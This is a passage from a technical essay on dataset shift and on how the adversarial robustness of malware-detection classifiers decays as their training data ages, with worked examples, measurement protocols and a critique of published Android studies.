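# Dataset shift and the decay of adversarial robustness in deployed classifiers

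## Dataset shift, adversarial examples and the question

Dataset shift is any difference between the distributions of the data a classifier learned from and the data it receives in use. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify an input correctly even when someone has altered it to fool the classifier. Both matter for a learned monitor, a trained classifier that watches a stream of inputs or outputs and flags harmful ones, such as malicious apps in an app store, intrusions in network traffic, or prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety rules. A monitor learns from past data, and its operators leave it running for months or years, during which other people have reasons to look for inputs it will miss.

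In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey imagined a consultancy that sells intrusion-detection software built on four-year-old data. He asked whether the software still works and, if not, whether the firm must repeat the whole analysis or can make some simple change. He was asking about ordinary accuracy, but the same questions apply to robustness, where the answers are harder to see.

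### A detector and its boundary

An app store might train a malware detector on one year's apps and run it unchanged for the next five years. The detector's input is a list of numbers, called features, that a program extracts from each app. A feature might record whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, or how often it makes a certain system call. Researchers call the space of these lists feature space and the set of real, working apps problem space.

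An app has features x and a label y. In the notation of *CITADEL* (2025), a framework for keeping malware detectors up to date, y is 1 for malware and 0 for benign software, and the detector computes a score between 0 and 1 that estimates $P(y=1 \mid x)$, the probability that an app with features x is malicious. The store flags the app if the score passes a threshold, such as one half. The points in feature space where the score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. Training fixes this boundary, which then stays the same for five years while the apps change.

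Researchers have run similar experiments. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, collected 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018, trained detectors on the first year and tested them on the other four. They labeled an app malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the rest. *McNdroid* (2026) covers a longer period, with detectors trained on apps from 2013 and test data that runs up to 2025. The train-test gap is the time between collecting the training data and collecting the test data.

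### The three pure types

In any given year, apps and their labels follow some joint distribution $P(x, y)$, which gives the frequency of each combination of features and label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, set out to tidy a literature full of rival names, and their first definition is as broad as it could be. Dataset shift occurs when the training and test distributions differ:

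$$P_{tr}(x, y) \neq P_{tst}(x, y)$$

Almost any five years of apps will satisfy that. To say something more useful, one splits the joint distribution into two factors, which one can do in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Each pure type of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. (Statisticians call input features "covariates".) For example, more apps may call a certain programming interface than before, but an app with given features is still just as likely to be malicious. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature. Their training inputs cluster around −2 and 2 and their test inputs around −1 and 1, but in both sets the probability of label 1 is $1/(1+e^{-x/0.2})$.

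In prior shift, the share of each class $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Here the effect on the right answer can surprise people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of malicious apps and 5% of benign ones ask for permission to send text messages. If 6% of all apps are malicious, then an app that asks for this permission is malicious with probability

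$$\frac{0.06 \times 0.60}{0.06 \times 0.60 + 0.94 \times 0.05} \approx 0.43$$

If malware's share is 16.3% instead, the same calculation gives 0.70. The best guess about the app changes from benign to malicious, even though malicious and benign apps behave as before. The two shares are the lowest and highest of the estimates that Kan and colleagues gathered for Android. They come from different collections of apps, so the gap between them is not evidence that malware's share rose over time, but it does show how uncertain that share is.

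The example also exposes a misprint in the paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Definition 3 defines prior shift as above, with $P(x \mid y)$ fixed, but the closing summary has $P(y \mid x)$ fixed instead. That cannot be what they meant, because if $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, malware's share can change only if $P(x)$ changes, which is covariate shift. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, restate the definition correctly and add that $P(y \mid x)$ may change under a prior shift when the classes overlap. The summary by Moreno-Torres and colleagues also reserves "dataset shift" for shifts that fit none of the pure types, which contradicts the broader sense in their Definition 1, and the broader sense is preferable.

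In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) give the example in *Transcending TRANSCEND* of a new malware family that looks just like benign software in the features the detector uses. The detector starts to misclassify apps of a kind it used to classify correctly.

### Which way the causes run

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift only for problems where the input causes the label, and prior shift only for problems where the label causes the input. Many later papers drop this condition. Storkey gives an example of the first kind of problem, in which smoking habits now affect whether a person has lung cancer in five years. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is an example of the second, because the disease causes the symptoms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define a form of concept shift for each direction.

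| Type of shift | Inputs cause labels | Labels cause inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ changes, $P(y \mid x)$ stays | does not arise |
| Prior shift | does not arise | $P(y)$ changes, $P(x \mid y)$ stays |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ changes, $P(x)$ stays | $P(x \mid y)$ changes, $P(y)$ stays |
| Mixed shift | $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ both change | $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$ both change |

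The reasoning behind the condition is that a causal mechanism can stay fixed while its inputs vary. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) gives the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. How people draw a 7 does not depend on how often they need one, so $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same when $P(y)$ changes, but $P(y \mid x)$ changes.

We cannot always distinguish the types of shift from their formulas alone, without knowing what causes what. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the assumptions of covariate shift and prior shift can both hold when the input fully determines the label. For example, if every malicious app requested the text-message permission and no benign app did, the permission would determine the label regardless of malware's share of apps, and a change in that share would satisfy both definitions.

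The two forms of concept shift look quite different to an operator. Suppose the store decides that aggressive adware, which it used to tolerate, now counts as malware. Only the labels change, so an operator who watches the unlabelled stream sees no difference. Suppose instead that malware authors switch from text-message fraud to stealing bank passwords, while malware's share of all apps stays the same. If labels cause inputs, this is also concept shift, but it will usually change the mix of features in the stream.

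One can argue that malware labels cause the inputs or that the inputs cause the labels. An author sets out to write something malicious, and that intention shapes the code, much as with the digit. But the label in the dataset comes later, from antivirus engines that examine the finished code. The literature does not settle the direction even for similar problems. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put credit-card fraud among the problems where inputs cause labels, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Storkey uses spam as his example of prior shift, which requires labels to cause inputs.

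What a shift is called depends on the assumed causal direction. Souza and colleagues describe a shift that moves every input two units in the same direction and leaves the class proportions unchanged. If labels cause inputs, this is a pure concept shift, since only $P(x \mid y)$ has changed. If inputs cause labels, both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ have changed, so it is a mixed shift, which fits none of the pure types.

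Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought mixed shifts were rarer than other shifts and considered them impossible to solve. Souza and colleagues see no reason to believe they are rare, and for malware this view looks right. Over five years, Android gains new interfaces, legitimate developers adopt them, malware families appear and die out, and the proportion of apps that are malware fluctuates. It would be surprising if a detector met only one type of shift in that time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, also notes that $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ often change at the same time in practice.

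### What security papers call "concept drift"

In most security papers, "concept drift" does not mean the same thing as "concept shift". Barbero and colleagues distinguish the three types of shift but call all of them concept drift. They say this usage is common in the security community, and they adopt it because in practice it is extremely hard to work out how much of the error each type causes. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) follow this usage in *ADAPT* for the same reason.

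Researchers who study data streams have the same habit. They define a "concept" as the whole joint distribution at a given moment, as in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), so any change in it is a drift. They partly restore the distinction by calling a change in $P(x)$ "virtual drift" and a change in $P(y \mid x)$ "real drift", though some papers count a drift as virtual only if $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed.

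Even within security, papers use "concept drift" differently. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on network attacks, uses the term only for a change in the behaviours themselves and calls a change in their frequency "data drift". *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, applies the term to changes in the conditional relationship between inputs and labels in its introduction, and to changes in the joint distribution in a later section. Prior shift also has many other names. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, list "label shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift", among others.

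Because the term is used loosely, a paper that reports a loss of robustness "under concept drift" has often shown only that robustness falls with time. That result does not show that the relation between features and labels changed, let alone that this change caused the loss. In a security paper, "concept drift" is most safely read as "dataset shift" unless the paper defines it more narrowly.

### Adversarial examples, budget and margin

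NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an adversarial example as a test input that an attacker has modified to change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants, while keeping the input similar to the original by some measure of distance. The attack budget is the limit on how far the attacker may alter the input. Without this limit, the concept would be trivial, since anyone can get past a malware detector by replacing the malicious app with a harmless one.

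Squeeze all the features into one number x, and let the detector flag every app with x above 0. The boundary is then the point 0, and an app's margin is its distance from that point. A budget of 1 allows the attacker to move x by at most 1. Here is what happens to five malicious apps:

| Position of the malicious app | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when unaltered? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
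| Flagged after the best attack? | no | no | no | yes | yes |

An attack can lower the score of the app at 0.8 to −0.2, so that it evades the detector, but can lower the score of the app at 2 only to 1. A correctly classified input withstands every attack within the budget if its margin is larger than the budget. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the detector classifies correctly, is four in five here. Robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly after the attack, is two in five.

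With many features, the margin becomes the shortest distance to the boundary in any direction open to the attacker, and the budget must be defined more carefully. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, each app has 166 features for permissions and similar declarations, and 288 counts of system calls. The attack may change only a limited number of features, and may change each count only by a limited amount. Permissions must remain 0 or 1, and counts must remain non-negative whole numbers. The attack operates in feature space, so it does not establish whether anyone could build a working app with the altered features.

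### The question

The same study found that robustness fell as the train-test gap grew, and it raised the question of whether the gap adds vulnerability beyond the loss of ordinary accuracy. The five apps show why this question matters. Suppose that by year five an app at −0.3 has replaced the one at 1.5. The detector misses the new app, so clean accuracy drops to three in five and robust accuracy drops to one in five. If the new app is at 0.6 instead, clean accuracy stays at four in five, but robust accuracy still drops to one in five. Robust accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases, but in the first case the detector misses the new app even without an attack.

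If robustness falls as the train-test gap grows, then, does knowing the type of shift explain the fall?

Storkey hoped that characterising a change would help people choose a technique to deal with it. For accuracy this can work very well. If only malware's share has changed, and the store knows the new share, it can put the new number into the sum above and leave the rest of the model alone. To explain changes in robustness, the type of shift would have to be useful in the same way. An engineer who knows that malware's share has gone from 6% to 16%, and that nothing else has changed, should be able to predict whether robust accuracy will fall, roughly how far at a given budget, and whether a new threshold will restore it or the store has to retrain. A label that is applied after the fall, and that would have fitted a rise equally well, doesn't help the engineer make any of these predictions.

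It is not clear that the types can meet that standard. Their definitions describe only data, whereas a margin also depends on where training left the boundary, and a budget depends on the attacker. The definitions also treat inputs as draws from a distribution, which is an odd way to describe an app that its author kept rewriting until it evaded the detector.

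## Measuring robustness as the training data ages

Before asking which type of shift made a monitor less robust, an engineer needs to know how far its robustness fell, and how much of the fall is just the ordinary loss of accuracy. The measurement takes five steps:

1. Date every sample.
2. Split the samples into periods, such as years.
3. Train the classifier on one period and fix its threshold there.
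4. Test it, unchanged, on each later period, and on samples from the training period that it did not learn from.
5. Attack every test set within the same budget, and record accuracy before and after.

This gives a curve of robust accuracy against the train-test gap. A single curve can mislead, because some years are easier than others. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) call this "temporal luck" in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. They trained a neural-network malware detector on each year of one Android dataset and tested it on the next. Its average F1 scores in four successive tests were 0.69, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, with recall, the share of malware that the detector flags. The detector would have looked much worse to someone who ran only the third test than to someone who ran only the fourth.

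So it is better to repeat the steps with several training periods. With *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of datasets that change over time (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), researchers can do this by training at every time step and testing on the next few, or they can use a single split date. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) present their results in a grid, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. Neither paper includes attacks, but the same grid works for robust accuracy.

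### Dating and splitting the samples

An Android app has several dates: a build date inside its code file, an upload date in the store, and the date someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on a file. The first version of *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) used the build date. In a check of 25,000 apps, the build date always matched VirusTotal's date.

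Chow and colleagues advise against using build dates. Attackers can easily change them, and Android's developer tools released after 2016 remove them by default. Old malware also comes back, so an app built in 2014 may still be reaching users in 2018. They rebuilt one dataset twice by the same build-date rules, once from the apps a public archive held in 2019 and once from those it held in 2025, and the two versions contained different mixes of malware families. Chow and colleagues recommend using the upload date instead. For other monitors, the equivalent is the date when the input would have reached the monitor. VirusTotal's dates are a poor substitute because, for malware uploaded to Google Play in 2023, they tracked the upload dates no better than random dates did.

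Labels also take time to stabilize. Antivirus engines keep revising their verdicts on a new file for about a year, so last month's malware is not yet ready to use as test data.

Pendlebury and colleagues then set three rules for the split:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- Within each test period, the malicious and benign samples must come from the same stretch of time.
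- Malware's share of the test data must be close to its share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The usual way to test a classifier, ten-fold cross-validation, breaks the first rule. It cuts the whole dataset at random into ten parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other nine. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random cut puts relatives of almost every malicious test app into the training data. In real use, a detector has no examples of families that do not exist yet. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on Drebin, a widely used Android detector, and Kan and colleagues repeated the test on their larger dataset. These are the F1 scores, with 10% malware throughout:

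| How the data was split | Apps from 2014–2016 | Apps from 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| All three rules kept | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Training on future data raises the score by more than 0.3 here. Breaking the second rule has a less predictable effect, and made the score too high on the first dataset and too low on the second. If all the malware is older than the benign apps, a detector can tell them apart by the Android API version they use, which has nothing to do with whether an app is malicious.

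This kind of leak probably inflates robust accuracy too, because a classifier trained on an app's close relatives is likely to place that app further from the decision boundary. If a researcher takes the starting figure from cross-validation and the later figures from time-ordered tests, part of the apparent decay comes from removing the leak. Some studies leave a gap between the training and test periods. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trains on malware from March to May 2024 and tests on malware from July to December, leaving out June.

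### Lost accuracy and added vulnerability

Suppose a test set has N inputs and the classifier's clean accuracy on it is A. The attack success rate s is the share of those correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. So AN inputs start out right, the attack spoils sAN of them, and A(1 − s)N survive. If the attack leaves wrong predictions wrong, no others count as right afterwards, and robust accuracy is

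$$R = A(1 - s)$$

The condition is reasonable, because an attacker whose malware already gets through has no reason to change it. But it can fail in an experiment if a script alters every input and accidentally makes the classifier detect some malware it had missed. If the script corrects a share c of the wrong predictions, robust accuracy rises by (1 − A)c. This is easy to fix by counting an input as robust only if the classifier gets it right both before and after the attack.

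For the app store, it makes sense to apply the formula to malware alone, because developers of benign apps are not trying to get them flagged. A is then the share of malware that the detector catches, and the store can track false alarms separately.

Now let A₀ and s₀ be the values at the start, and A₁ and s₁ the values some years later. The fall in robust accuracy is A₀(1 − s₀) − A₁(1 − s₁). To split it, imagine a halfway point where accuracy has already dropped to A₁ but attacks succeed only as often as before. Robust accuracy there would be A₁(1 − s₀). Subtracting and adding this term gives

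$$R_0 - R_1 = (A_0 - A_1)(1 - s_0) + A_1(s_1 - s_0)$$

The first part, lost accuracy, consists of inputs that the classifier now gets wrong without an attack but that would have survived one at the old attack success rate. The second part, added vulnerability, comes from attacks succeeding more often against predictions that are still correct.

Suppose clean accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.80 while attack success rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Robust accuracy then falls by 0.20, from 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Lost clean accuracy accounts for 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 of this fall, and added vulnerability accounts for 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. Reporting only the total would make the fall look like a problem of attacks, although more than half of it comes from errors the classifier would make without any attack.

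One weakness of the split is that it depends on the order of the two steps. If the rise in attack success is counted before the drop in accuracy, the same total fall divides into 0.105 and 0.095. The difference is small here but grows when both changes are large, so it helps to state the order used.

The other is that s is an average over the inputs the classifier still gets right, and this group changes. In the previous section's example of five malicious apps, consider the case where an app at −0.3 replaces the one at 1.5. At first the detector catches four apps and an attack can hide two of them, so s is 1/2. Later it catches three and an attack can hide the same two, so s is 2/3. The formula attributes half of the fall to added vulnerability, although the detector has only lost an app with a large margin, and none of the apps it still catches has become easier to hide. When s rises, it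 therefore helps to look at the margins, or at how many correctly classified inputs fall within the budget.

One can also measure s by itself. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this with an attack that transplants pieces of benign apps into malware and may query the detector up to twenty times. It tests seven Android detectors, using only malware that all seven caught before the attack, so that a loss of ordinary accuracy could not raise the success rate. The attack succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the training year, and 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% of the time on malware from one, two and three years later. This is good evidence that vulnerability can grow separately from lost accuracy. But malware that all seven detectors catch is probably easier to recognise than most, so one should not combine these rates with a single detector's accuracy to calculate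 its robust accuracy.

### Harder data or an older model

Robust accuracy can fall on later data because that data is harder, even if the model is not out of date. In that case, a model trained on the later data would also score lower on it than the old model scored on data from its own period.

Studies of ordinary accuracy face the same ambiguity. Yao and colleagues trained a model to tell male from female students in American yearbook photos taken before 1970. It got 98.0% right on held-out photos from those years and 79.5% on later ones. Accuracy dropped on all six tasks in their benchmark. They report an average drop of 20%, but their listed figures for standard training average about 11 points, or 15% of the starting score. They also trained models on both periods together and concluded that the drops come from the shift, not from a difference in difficulty between the periods. Their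 benchmark cannot show how common such drops are, because they included only datasets that had them.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) are less sure about the cause. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, they compare the old model with one trained in the test year itself. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested at time τ, their basic measure is

$$g(t, \tau) = \frac{A(t, \tau)}{A(\tau, \tau)}$$

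This measure is the share of a new model's accuracy that the old model still reaches. On the yearbook photos, around 1970, one model scored 99% on its own period and 77% on later photos. That 77% was about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later photos, so those models must have scored around 86%. Roughly 13 of the 22 points lost therefore came from the later photos being harder, and 9 from the model's age.

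Iovine and colleagues apply this to clean accuracy, but we can also use it for robust accuracy. In the worked example, the old model's robust accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.56. Suppose a model trained in the test year scores 0.70 on that year's data under the same attack. The new model's score is 0.06 below the old model's original 0.76, and this part of the fall comes from harder data. The remaining 0.14 comes from the old model's age. The old model now reaches 0.56/0.70, or 80%, of the new model's robust accuracy.

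The two splits answer different questions, and with one more number we can combine them. Suppose the new model's 0.70 comes from a clean accuracy of 0.875 and an attack success rate of 0.20. The fall then divides like this:

| | Harder data | Old model's age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Added vulnerability | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

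In this case, all of the added vulnerability comes from the model's age. If the new model's attack success rate had matched the old model's 0.30, the engineer would know that retraining alone does not lower it.

For the comparison to work, the two models must differ only in age. They need the same design and the same amount of training data, and the attacker must put equal effort into both. If the test year supplies too little training data, the new model will do badly and that year's data will look harder than it is. Holzinger and Colletti train each model on everything up to its cutoff, as a firm that retrains regularly would. This creates the opposite imbalance, because their later models get more data than their earlier ones.

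Training and testing the new model on samples from the same year also deliberately breaks the first of Pendlebury and colleagues' rules. The two sets will share malware families, which makes the model look better than it is. The starting figure of 0.76 should therefore come from held-out samples from the old model's training year, chosen in the same way, so that both models get the same advantage.

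Iovine and colleagues offer a related measure for operators deciding how long to leave a monitor running. Their stability horizon is how long a model keeps at least a chosen fraction of a new model's accuracy. With the fraction set at 60%, a model that classified land use from satellite images lasted about five years on average. A store concerned about attacks would probably set the fraction much higher and apply it to robust accuracy.

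### What can fake or hide a decay

A robustness test that uses a weak attack can miss decay entirely. Suppose a detector catches three malicious apps with margins of 0.8, 1.5 and 2, and three from a later year with margins of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Within a budget of 1, the best attack hides one of the first three and all of the second three. A weaker attack that never finds a change bigger than 0.5 hides none in either year, so the detector appears equally robust in both. In McFadden and colleagues' tests against one detector, an older attack succeeded 25.2% of the time and theirs 90.2%, with the same set of possible changes and the same number of queries.

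An attack that is too strong also masks decay. With a budget of 3, an attacker could hide all six apps. When McFadden and colleagues gave their attack full access to ordinary detectors, it succeeded 99.9% of the time on average over three years, which left almost no room for an increase. It is safest to run the strongest available attack at several budgets, including some small enough that most inputs survive. The attack must also be equally strong in every year. An attack that searches with a stand-in for the real detector may do better on some years' apps than on others, and the age of the attack method also complicates the comparison.

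A change in class balance can move different scores in opposite directions. Suppose a detector clears 98% of benign apps and still catches 30% of malware after an attack, in every year. If only the class balance changes, with malware rising from 6% of the first test set to 16.3% of the last, robust accuracy over all apps falls from 0.94 to 0.87, while F1 on the same attacked apps rises from 0.37 to 0.43. Pendlebury and colleagues found an extreme case in F1 measured without an attack. They trained Drebin on data that was 90% malware, and its F1 was 0.45 on test data with 10% malware and 0.94 on test data with 90%. Recall stayed the same because they changed the balance by removing benign apps. If malware's share of the store really rises, the store has a bigger problem, but reporting the two classes separately alongside their shares shows this more clearly than a combined score does.

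A change in how researchers collect or label samples can look like the effect of age. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from Google Play and got an F1 of 0.78 on other apps from that store, but only 0.27 on apps from other markets, a drop unrelated to time. If the later years of a dataset include a larger share of apps from other markets, F1 will fall over those years for that reason alone. When McFadden and colleagues required four antivirus engines instead of two to call an app malware, their attack's average success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. A dataset that switched from the two-engine rule to the four-engine rule halfway through would show a sudden loss of robustness.

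How far accuracy falls also depends on where it started. On the yearbook photos, one of Holzinger and Colletti's convolutional networks averaged about 92.8% on the period it was trained on and lost 13.9 points on later ones. Their simplest network started at about 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. They conclude that the models that fit their own period best decay fastest. But guessing gets 50% on this task, so the simple network could lose only about 19 points before it did no better than guessing. It lost 37% of its lead over guessing, while the convolutional network lost 32%. Robust accuracy also has a lower limit, zero, so a detector that starts at 0.10 can lose at most 0.10.

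Summary scores can hide a decay in plain sight. Pendlebury and colleagues condense a curve into a number they call Area Under Time:

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}$$

Here $f_k$ is the score in the k-th of N test periods, and the first and last periods count half as much as the others. They use the metric for F1, and McFadden and colleagues also use it for attack success. It measures the average height of the curve but captures little of its slope. A detector whose robust accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.70, 0.62 and then 0.56 scores 0.66, the same as one that stays at 0.66 throughout.

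Finally, periods often differ in size, and scores from small ones are noisy. The Android dataset that runs from 2014 to 2018 has only 75 apps for December 2016, and leaving out that month raised a detector's average score from 0.46 to 0.49. Holzinger and Colletti leave periods with too few samples blank. *DRIFT* (2026) studies detectors for the machine-generated domain names that malware uses. It corrects for differences in dataset size between years and still finds that all three detectors miss many more malicious names as the gap between training and testing widens.

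Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 samples per period, which is enough for many purposes but not always for measuring attack success. If 10% of the samples are malware and the detector catches 80% of it, then s is calculated from only 80 apps. If the true value of s is 0.30, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, as large as the rise from 0.20 to 0.30 in the worked example. Reducing the margin to three points would require about 900 detected malicious apps per period.

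## What studies across years of data have found

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, the Android study from May 2026, has the longest record of robustness over time. It found that robust accuracy fell on both kinds of device and with both kinds of features it covers. It gives much weaker evidence that old detectors also become easier to attack, apart from the malware they already miss without an attack. McFadden and colleagues provide better evidence for this, as do some experiments on photographs that don't involve change over time.

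### How the Android study worked

The study uses KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, and groups the apps by the year of their last update. One part holds 78,137 apps that ran on real phones, and the other holds 63,991 that ran on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Each detector uses either static features (permissions and similar declarations) or dynamic features (system-call counts). The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier: a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, nearest neighbours and four neural networks.

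Some of these classifiers have no usable gradient, the calculation that shows which small change to an input would raise the error most. So the researchers trained a stand-in on the same data, a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They built altered apps against the stand-in and then gave them to the seven detectors. They used two attacks:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) takes one step in the direction that the gradient gives.
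- SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates that direction from random trial changes, over fifty steps and three restarts.

After either attack, a script moved the altered features back to permitted values. A system-call count could differ from its original value by at most one.

Because the stand-in is a logistic regression, FGSM picks the same features for every malicious app and pushes them the same way. If the model has weights w and gives an app the score p, the gradient of its error is $(p-y)\,w$, where y is 1 for every malicious app. The gradient therefore differs between malicious apps only in length. An app that already has one of the chosen permissions cannot gain it again, which probably explains why nine attempted edits to static features changed only about 4.3 on the emulator and 4.9 on phones.

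The researchers used three protocols. They trained and tested on separate apps from one year (same-year). They trained on one year and tested the unchanged model on other years (cross-year). They also trained on all years up to a cutoff and tested on later ones (expanding-window). As a control, they trained on a sample of all past years, meant to match the size of a single year's training set, to check whether any benefit comes from more history or just from more data. In a second control, they trained only on the latest three years.

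### The fall and its size

Two numbers summarise the decay. As before, R is robust accuracy (which the study calls adversarial accuracy), s is the attack success rate, and 0 and 1 mark the starting point and the later date:

$$\text{RobustDrop} = R_0 - R_1 \qquad\qquad \text{AAF} = \frac{s_1}{s_0 + \varepsilon}$$

AAF is the Adversarial Amplification Factor, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A factor of 2 means that the attack succeeds about twice as often as at the start. The factor is misleading when attacks rarely succeed. If the success rate s rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the factor is about 3, although the attack succeeds against only two more predictions in a thousand. The study therefore interprets the factor only where the starting rate is not negligible.

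RobustDrop is measured from a same-year test, apparently the one for the training year, because the study describes plots in which each training year has its own baseline and later test years fall below it. RobustDrop therefore combines the effect of age with the effect of harder data. The researchers trained a model on every year, so they could probably separate the two effects without new experiments.

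RobustDrop under FGSM rose with the gap in all four settings. These are the Spearman correlations for cross-year models, which would be 1 if every longer gap brought a larger drop:

| | Dynamic features | Static features |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator | 0.68 (p = 0.010) | 0.76 (p = 0.003) |
| Phones | 0.56 (p = 0.046) | 0.69 (p = 0.009) |

The p-values match what these correlations would give with thirteen data points, so the study probably took one median RobustDrop for each gap from 0 to 12 years. If so, the first value is zero by definition, and the last comes from a single pair of years, 2008 and 2020. Only models trained in 2008, 2009 or 2010 can be tested at a gap of ten years or more. Android phones first went on sale in 2008, and a detector trained on the first apps for a new system may generalise badly for reasons other than its age. In the study's figures, RobustDrop was larger for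 earlier training years.

This confound does not explain everything, because the study also reports that robust accuracy declined within each training year as the same models were tested on later apps. The decline was steep for models trained between 2008 and 2011 and milder for later ones. The direction of the trend is therefore believable, but the correlations are of little use for predicting how fast a detector trained today would decay. A fairer comparison would hold the gap between training and testing at, say, three years and compare the drop across training years.

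### How much is added vulnerability

The study reports these results for FGSM on later years. "One year" is the cross-year protocol, and "all past years" is the expanding window.

| Device and features | Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, dynamic | One year | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.003 | 0.180 |
| | All past years | 0.605 | 0.572 | 0.031 | 0.227 |
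| | Sample of past years | 0.539 | 0.491 | 0.026 | 0.234 |
| | Latest three years | 0.634 | 0.604 | 0.029 | 0.202 |
| Emulator, static | One year | 0.807 | 0.498 | 0.222 | 0.105 |
| | All past years | 0.827 | 0.563 | 0.256 | 0.036 |
| | Sample of past years | 0.805 | 0.539 | 0.288 | 0.068 |
| | Latest three years | 0.807 | 0.508 | 0.298 | 0.105 |
| Phones, dynamic | One year | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.002 | 0.169 |
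| | All past years | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.026 | 0.187 |
| | Sample of past years | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.023 | 0.185 |
| | Latest three years | 0.688 | 0.675 | 0.015 | 0.175 |
| Phones, static | One year | 0.861 | 0.596 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| | All past years | 0.874 | 0.615 | 0.236 | 0.014 |
| | Sample of past years | 0.865 | 0.642 | 0.188 | 0.036 |
| | Latest three years | 0.860 | 0.530 | 0.278 | 0.068 |

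In the first row, the emulator models with dynamic features had an accuracy of 0.743 on later years without an attack and 0.728 with one, so the attack lowered accuracy by 0.015. Added vulnerability cannot exceed that amount. RobustDrop, the fall in accuracy under attack, was 0.180, so at least 0.165 of it, or about 92%, must come from lower accuracy without an attack. On phones, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.009, and RobustDrop was 0.169. The median amplification factors were 0.22 for emulators and 0.17 for phones, which means that the attack typically succeeded less often on later years than in the training year.

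This provides very little evidence about whether dynamic features resist attack. The attack could change each system-call count by at most one, and a program that makes hundreds of calls will look much the same afterwards. Robust accuracy under such a weak attack is almost the same as clean accuracy, so the two produce nearly the same curve when plotted against the gap.

FGSM succeeded against models with static features at rates of 0.222 on the emulator and 0.182 on phones. But the median amplification factors were 1.015 and 0.999, so the attack typically succeeded about as often on later apps as on apps from the training year. The study's evidence for added vulnerability comes from particular configurations, mainly static features and early training years, where robust accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy and attack success rose. A median near 1 is compatible with such cases but does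 not support a general claim that attacks become more effective as detectors age. The study appropriately limits its conclusion to an association that depends on the configuration and does not claim a cause.

I would have liked to split the static fall in the same way as the dynamic one, but the numbers do not allow it.

For the emulator models trained on one year, the formula A(1 − s) gives a robust accuracy of 0.807 × 0.778, or 0.628, but the table lists 0.498. Averaging over many runs cannot explain the gap, because the attack lowers accuracy by at most s in any single run, so average robust accuracy must be at least 0.807 − 0.222, or 0.585. The columns are probably medians, which do not combine in this way, or they come from different sets of runs. The dynamic rows have a smaller mismatch of the same kind, so the 92% above is approximate, although an attack success rate of 0.003 supports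 the same conclusion.

### What retraining changed

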